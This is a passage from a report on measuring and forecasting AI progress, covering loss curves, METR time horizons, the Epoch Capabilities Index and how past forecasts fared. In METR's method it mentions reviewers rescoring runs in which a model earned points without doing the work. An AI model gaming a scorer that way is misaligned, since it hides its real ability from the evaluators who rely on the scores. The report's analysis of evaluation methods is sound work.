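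Outsiders can't tell from the loss how OpenAI achieved it, because many combinations of model size, data and technique would produce 0.732. Raschka regrets that the chart has no figures for training computing. Outsiders also can't compare the loss with Hoffmann's 1.94 or a rival's result, because the test texts differ and the tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may differ too. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can change the loss per token even if the model is no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

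There is also an unknown minimum, the counterpart of E in Hoffmann's formula. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that Pachocki acknowledges this, and that small reductions near the minimum could bring large gains in intelligence. If the minimum for this code is 0.60, the unreleased model has removed 18% of the avoidable error that remained in GPT-6.2 Astra, but if the minimum is 0.70, the model has removed almost half.

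Forecasting the model's abilities is harder still. The Liberty Times reports that OpenAI saw important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8, and breakthroughs on some open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say which, and existing tests may not cover them. The unreleased model's loss is 0.732, which falls between 0.76 and that range. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. OpenAI matched abilities to losses only after seeing both, and its reinforcement learning may have improved over the same months.

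Converting the loss into an index score doesn't work well either. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.027 and the ECI score rose by ten points. At that rate, the unreleased model should score about ten points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. But applying the same rate to the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would put the latter at about 200. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, entered Epoch's index at 166, so the conversion must be badly wrong for recent models.

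Three METR researchers have noticed the same mismatch across the whole series. In a research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they point out that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break matching the one in the loss. They tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens while answering. If so, benchmark scores could rise quickly while the loss is almost flat, as they did when reasoning models arrived, and would not necessarily rise faster when the loss falls faster.

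The fast rate may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That flat stretch would explain why Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, since recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov's results count against this, because measuring loss on code rather than web text made little difference in open-weight models.

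Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives the catch-up explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, extending the line at 0.156 a year would overstate future falls in loss.

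### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Forecasts based on loss and those based on benchmark scores both extrapolate from what models have done so far. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but argues that it fails for tasks that AI can't do at all. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation. Someone extending the trends of 2016 would have forecast improvements in the abilities AI already had and missed these new ones.

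Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that a cognitive task is possible and shows roughly what resources it requires. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough for training. Developers already have that much computing and, for most tasks, as much data as a person learns from, but they lack learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution produced those, and Erdil uses thermodynamic limits to argue that it took far less than 10^45 operations to do so.

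To turn this into a forecast, Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find such algorithms is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between the total developers have used so far, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing.

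This method is weak because its result depends mostly on the assumed range. The upper limit is a physical ceiling on evolution's search, not an estimate of what engineers need. If the range ended at 10^36, the calculation would give 50% instead of 20%. No experiment supports one endpoint over the other, and evidence from new models hardly affects either.

Erdil's argument about which tasks AI will learn first has held up better. He expected AI to reach human level in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has given people very efficient algorithms for those two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this, as does the finding that visual perception caused most of the errors on Google's exam of easy questions. But the categories are broad. Scientific reasoning also includes choosing a research direction, and OpenAI's staff still complain about their agents'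 judgement there.

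## Measuring the rate of progress with time horizons and capability indices

To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers need a scale that covers several generations of models. A single benchmark rarely does, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, sometimes within months. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, which puts one-minute and two-day tasks on the same scale.

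### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, 228 of them in the version it released in January 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and comes with a program that scores the result.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who re-analyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time and uses an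 expert's estimate.

Next, the model attempts each task six times without help, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs in which it earned the points without doing the work, and rescore them. To reduce all these results to one number, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's length in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR fits α and β separately for each model. α reflects how able the model is, and β reflects how much its odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

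Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon is then 2^7, or 128 minutes. For 80% success, the log-odds have to be 1.39, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes, about a fifth as long. The same model would succeed on an eight-hour task 24% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

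The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, though people often take them for the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do one particular two-hour job.

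### Why the doubling time fell

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives an estimate of 3.6 months. In sequence, these figures suggest that progress almost doubled in speed within 20 months, but they are based on different sets of models and tasks.

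METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the January estimates, has enough detail to separate the causes of the shorter doubling time. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023, so leaving out the early models shortens it by 31 days. Switching to the new tasks shortens it by another 34 days, to 131 days (4.3 months). Newer models explain little of that second reduction, because the two estimates use mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the growth between them look faster.

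METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which it attributes to expanding the suite without rigid selection rules. The estimates are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 107 to 161 days for the new one and 129 to 211 days for the old one. For models since 2024 alone, the January data gave 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is shorter than November's headline figure. METR changed its tasks again in November, so the fall from 4.3 to 3.6 months does not by itself show that progress sped up during 2026.

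There is still no sign of the slowdown that some people expected. After the January revision, a forum post called *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year.

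These differences greatly change projections of the trend. If the best model today has a horizon of 16 hours, the best model a year from now would have a horizon of about 52 hours at the March 2025 rate, 111 hours at the January 2026 rate and 161 hours at the November rate.

The starting value is uncertain too. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The table below applies that interval to the 16-hour example.

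| Horizon today | After a year, doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 16 hours | 35 hours | 50 hours |
| 16 hours | 52 hours | 111 hours | 161 hours |
| 66 hours | 217 hours | 457 hours | 665 hours |

The results range from two working days to about four months of full-time work. The starting value accounts for a factor of 13 of this range, and the doubling time for a factor of three. The choice between the slowest and fastest rates would matter as much as the uncertainty about where models are now only after about 2.3 years.

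The corners of the table somewhat exaggerate the range. METR's intervals show how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of tasks. If the long tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, the horizons of all recent models are too high, so the growth from one model to the next is better known than either model's horizon.

### Saturation and the cost of harder tests

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the upper limit of their ability.

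METR had anticipated this. Its January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But people had been timed on only five of those 31 tasks, and the other lengths were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

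*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for models at the time, so one or two more successes would lengthen a model's time horizon significantly. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers train on for commercial reasons. A company could therefore unintentionally raise its models' time horizons without improving them as much at other work.

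Spreading the tasks over a wider range of difficulty has limited benefit because, as the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes, there is a trade-off between range and precision. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test measures models near that level precisely but tells others apart badly. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the test covers more models, but its results are noisy because it has few questions at each level. Getting both range and precision requires writing more questions.

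Saturation weakens conclusions about what a model cannot do much more than conclusions about what it can do. A model that completes 30-hour tasks has shown that it can do them, even if many other models have too. To show that a model cannot do 100-hour tasks, testers need 100-hour tasks that it fails and good reason to think they got its best performance. The longest tasks in METR's January suite were rated at about 30 hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 therefore reflects the model's performance, but the upper end of 66 hours, which a safety team would depend on to rule out a dangerous ability, mostly reflects a lack of longer tasks.

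New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, and timing two people on every one, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work. That would easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks. Many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars. Failed attempts would add to the cost, since METR uses only the times from successful attempts.

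Testers can't save money by building long tasks out of short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task by METR's definition is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

More money also wouldn't remove the delay involved in timing people on long tasks. At 40 hours a week, a person needs 3.6 months to finish a task of about 620 hours. If models' time horizons double in that period, then by the time METR had timed someone on such a task, the next generation of models could already do tasks twice as long as models could when the timing began.

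*BRIDGE* (2026) presents a way to estimate how long tasks take people without timing someone on every task. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, relates difficulty to human completion time on the tasks where that time is known, and uses this relationship to predict times for the rest. This should work well for untimed tasks that are about as long as the timed ones. For much longer tasks, the prediction assumes that the same relationship holds, and testers most need to check that assumption on those tasks.

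### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage with a new suite. Newsroom America reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. On tasks whose results a program can check, the horizon kept growing exponentially. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but the lengths of its longest tasks are again estimates, and errors in them would affect the measured horizons of the strongest models.

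The open-ended tasks test the judgement that AI research needs. Models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. They also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

None of the models' evaluation designs was found useful, but how bad that result is depends on how often METR's staff would find a colleague's first proposal useful. The models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating seems to conflict with the finding that none was useful, but both could be true if the bar is lower than what staff would require to adopt a design.

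Verbal grades can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Two more years of such ratings might show steady improvement without letting us predict when models will match a good researcher. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who often criticises claims of rapid progress, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

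After the update, the rate of progress is therefore still measured best on coding and similar tasks. Trials on real work, including OpenAI's and Epoch AI's, suggest that models are less capable at it than at those tasks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI addresses saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks into one index, the ECI, so that harder benchmarks can still measure progress after models master easier ones. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* compares this to chess, where players are rated by their results against each other and puzzles can be rated by who solves them. In the ECI, AI models correspond to the players and benchmarks to the puzzles.

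Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope k determines how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100% as capability increases. If C equals D, the model scores 50%.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. At difficulty 4, the predicted scores would be 0.1% and 1.7%, which would barely distinguish the models, so the index needs benchmarks at many difficulty levels.

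Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula can still compare models through overlapping tests. If an old model and a newer one took the same easy test, and the newer one and today's best took the same hard test, it can place all three on one scale. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

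Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. In November 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the extrapolated trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

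The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is false but useful. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Its errors also had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A developer that concentrates on subjects with many benchmarks could raise its models' index scores faster than their general ability.

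Saturation also causes problems within the index. Under its formula, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so a perfect score must be trimmed slightly before it can be converted into a distance between model and benchmark. Trimming to 99.9% instead of 99% makes that distance 50% larger. In November 2026, Epoch rebuilt the index with Bayesian statistics. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this trimming. The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it.

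The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, which corresponds to a horizon doubling about every four months. This rate is close to METR's 2026 figures, but the two estimates are only partly independent because Ho and colleagues used METR's data to convert between the scales.

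### Testing for acceleration

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a straight line already means exponential growth. Acceleration means that the line bends upwards and the doubling time gets shorter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports acceleration in 2024, with the best ECI score rising 90% faster from April and METR's time horizon growing 40% faster from October.

An apparent change in trend is easy to find if one looks for it, so *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) used a stricter test. It applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, using only models released before a cutoff.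 It then used the curves to predict the results of the following months, moved the cutoff forward by one release, and repeated the exercise. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their errors over six months, which penalises a flexible curve that follows past data closely but predicts badly.

On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, curves that bend upwards fit the data better than a single straight line. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit best overall. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held when Epoch prepared the data in other ways, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

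WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not been training for conditions like these. Epoch AI suggests this may be why, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in the trend reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The test is therefore strong evidence that progress on such tasks sped up around 2024, but only weak evidence about other areas.

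Several upward-bending curves made about equally accurate predictions, but they diverge quickly beyond the data, so the future rate of progress remains uncertain. A coming plateau would be just as hard to detect. METR has considered fitting an S-shaped curve to its time horizon data, but the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

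More recent data suggest a second acceleration, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It estimated that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the estimate's interval is about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Since the comparison period starts around the time of the 2024 bend, this speed-up comes on top of most of that one.

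METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Even for those who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measured speed-up is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

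### Whether equal steps on a chart are equal steps in ability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, rejects the assumption behind all these tests that a rise of ten points, or a doubling of the horizon, means the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a scale on which each unit is the same increase in AI capability. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a very large improvement in what a model can do, and a large gain could reflect a small one. For example, any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less.

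Under METR's formula, whether progress appears to speed up or slow down depends on the scale used. If four models released a year apart had time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, progress measured in hours would accelerate, with yearly gains of 1, 2 and 4 hours. Measured in doublings, it would be steady at one per year. On a benchmark made up only of one-hour tasks, with β = 0.6 for every model, the models would score 50%, 65%, 77% and 86%, so progress would appear to slow down. All three descriptions are correct, and no further measurement of these models could show which one describes "capability".

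Lewis grants that scores can still rank models, but he objects to using them to answer questions of quantity, such as whether progress is accelerating or how large an improvement a new model is. Answering these requires choosing a scale, and that choice can determine the answer.

METR's scale seems less arbitrary than most because it uses a real unit, hours of human effort. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well that effort tracks difficulty for AI. They took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and replaced log2(t) in the formula with a curve whose slope could vary. The fitted curve was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. For an AI model, a 25-minute task in this collection is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both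 are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did, by all 12 measures the two statisticians tried. The estimates changed substantially for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

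This undermines METR's trend less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and much better than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart seems to have been a good record of ability on its tasks, even where its labels in minutes were wrong.

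That ability scale partly addresses Lewis's point. Steps of equal size on it multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task in the collection, to the extent that the formula fits. This gives "equal steps" a definite meaning, but only for METR's tasks. The scale doesn't measure how much a step is worth to an employer or how much danger it adds.

The more serious warning concerns tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data Nguyen and Fithian analysed. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of time beyond that point. Horizons could grow quickly across another flat stretch, say between one week and one month, with little real improvement in the models, or stall on a steep stretch while models kept getting better. METR's standard fit would not reveal either kind of stretch, because it assumes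 a straight line.

In other kinds of work, human time may be a poor guide to how well AI will do. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles and found it useful for ranking models. The paper warns that the resulting horizons depend on the people timed and the puzzles chosen, and that they are "benchmark-specific" summaries that don't explain how models solve problems.

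Claims about which system is better withstand both objections. If Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 on the same tasks under the same conditions, it is better at those tasks, whatever the scale. Claims about the rate of progress also hold up if they include the scale and the tasks. For example, "The 50% horizon on METR's software tasks has been doubling about every four months" is meaningful, and later results could contradict it. The claim that progress sped up in 2024 has more support than any single chart could give it, because it holds on three measures built in different ways, though all three draw on similar subjects.

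Time horizons and capability indices don't support calling one AI system "twice as capable" as another, or claiming that AI is improving 1.9 times as fast as before without naming Anthropic's index as the measure. Projecting to month-long tasks requires a further assumption about how difficulty grows, which results on tasks of up to 30 hours can't test. Results on a specified task avoid these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6.2 Astra always did, and a defender can act on that without knowing how many units of capability separate them.

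## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

By late 2026, enough forecasts about AI had reached their target dates to check how well people extrapolate trends in the field. Grading a forecast requires a clearly defined event, a date and a probability.

A common grade for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he once put the chance of AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027 at 7%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives him a score of 0.86. For a quantity, forecasters usually state a median and a range. The result should fall outside a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile 40% of the time.

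One bad score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 7% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster takes many resolved forecasts, to see whether about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance occurred. Resolved forecasts are scarce in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts this scarcity among the field's main weaknesses.

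### AI 2027 against the events of 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. The scenario included many specific numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their predictions for 2025 with actual outcomes and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

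A pace of 65% means that progress was 65% of what was predicted for the same period. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

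The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse guide. The result for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast it is compared with. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's own 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

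By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and revised the overall figure to 75% of the scenario's pace. In August the group put it at 70% to 90%. At 65%, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from around August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it somewhat later than simple division suggests, because they thought growth in computing and staff would slow.

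The forecasters graded themselves, which is not ideal, though they published every prediction and its resolution in a spreadsheet. A more basic problem is that AI 2027 is one story with no probability attached. Todd points out that it described the path its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. A pace of 75% is therefore evidence against the story, but weaker evidence about their overall views.

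### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, have been easier to grade. In a December 2024 survey, she registered predictions for the end of 2025. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, expecting the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of about $17 billion. The survey's organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion, although she suspects they had given her too low a starting figure.

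On 14 January 2026 she published a new set of forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, which she defined as the leading company being able to fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress.

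Cotra's time-horizon forecast held up for only a few weeks. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which it estimated at about 12 hours after a correction. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four in all six attempts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

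She also explains in the post where she went wrong. She had started from five hours and assumed two doublings a year, a rule of thumb based on the whole period since 2019, then raised the result slightly. The strict version of that trend gives about 16 hours at the end of 2026. The rate measured since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the rate for 2025 alone gives 54. She concludes that one year of data would have served her better than seven. Using only the latest year works better when a trend is steepening, but a single year contains few models, so one unusually good release can distort the estimate.

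Her index forecast also looks low. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, but Epoch rebuilt the index that month, so the comparison with 169 is rough. She also listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't manage by the end of the year, and expected to be right about roughly four of them. One was writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal "from scratch". Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician guided the search, so people could disagree about whether that counts as "from scratch".

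### Experts and superforecasters

Panels average out individual quirks. The largest regular panel includes AI scientists, industry figures, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round held between 20 April and 11 May.

The panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people at most mental work. The institute defined it as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast whether and when more than half its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it happens,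 a median year of 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

Assuming that AGI arrives this century, experts give it a 25% chance of arriving before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. News reports tend to leave out that assumption. Without it, someone who held exactly these views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and would not reach 50% until about 2057.

Those dates are too distant to check, but the same people also made a nearer-term forecast. For METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters in 2028. If it doubles every four months, it would grow from three hours to eight in less than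 six months.

Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Allowing six to 18 months for what those executives promised in six would have produced a good forecast. Todd's own forecasts on the panel also underestimated progress. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

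| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% (AI 2027) | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (a 2025 survey) | 81% |
| Revenue rate of three AI companies, December 2025 | $17 billion (Cotra) | $30.5 billion |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (panel experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
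| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | about 2054 (AI researchers, 2024) | 2026 |

The last row, from a survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, shows the largest error. The Riemann hypothesis is on the Millennium Prize list, so the median forecast was off by about 28 years.

The misses in this table are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters who expected a return to the older trend were wrong about mathematics, time horizons and revenue together. Most entries also concern verifiable tasks. Todd notes that he and most others were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record supports raising forecasts for benchmarks, and perhaps for revenue, but it is little help in predicting how soon AI will do most office work.

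### Disagreement about the event

Much of the difference between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050 can come from how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a strange gap between such closely related events. Rephrasing a question without changing its definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

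Sarma and colleagues add that people who agree on the definition and have the same information, sometimes in the same organisation, still forecast very different dates. METR (2025) says it ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagree about how to interpret capability measurements. The survey covered eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters.

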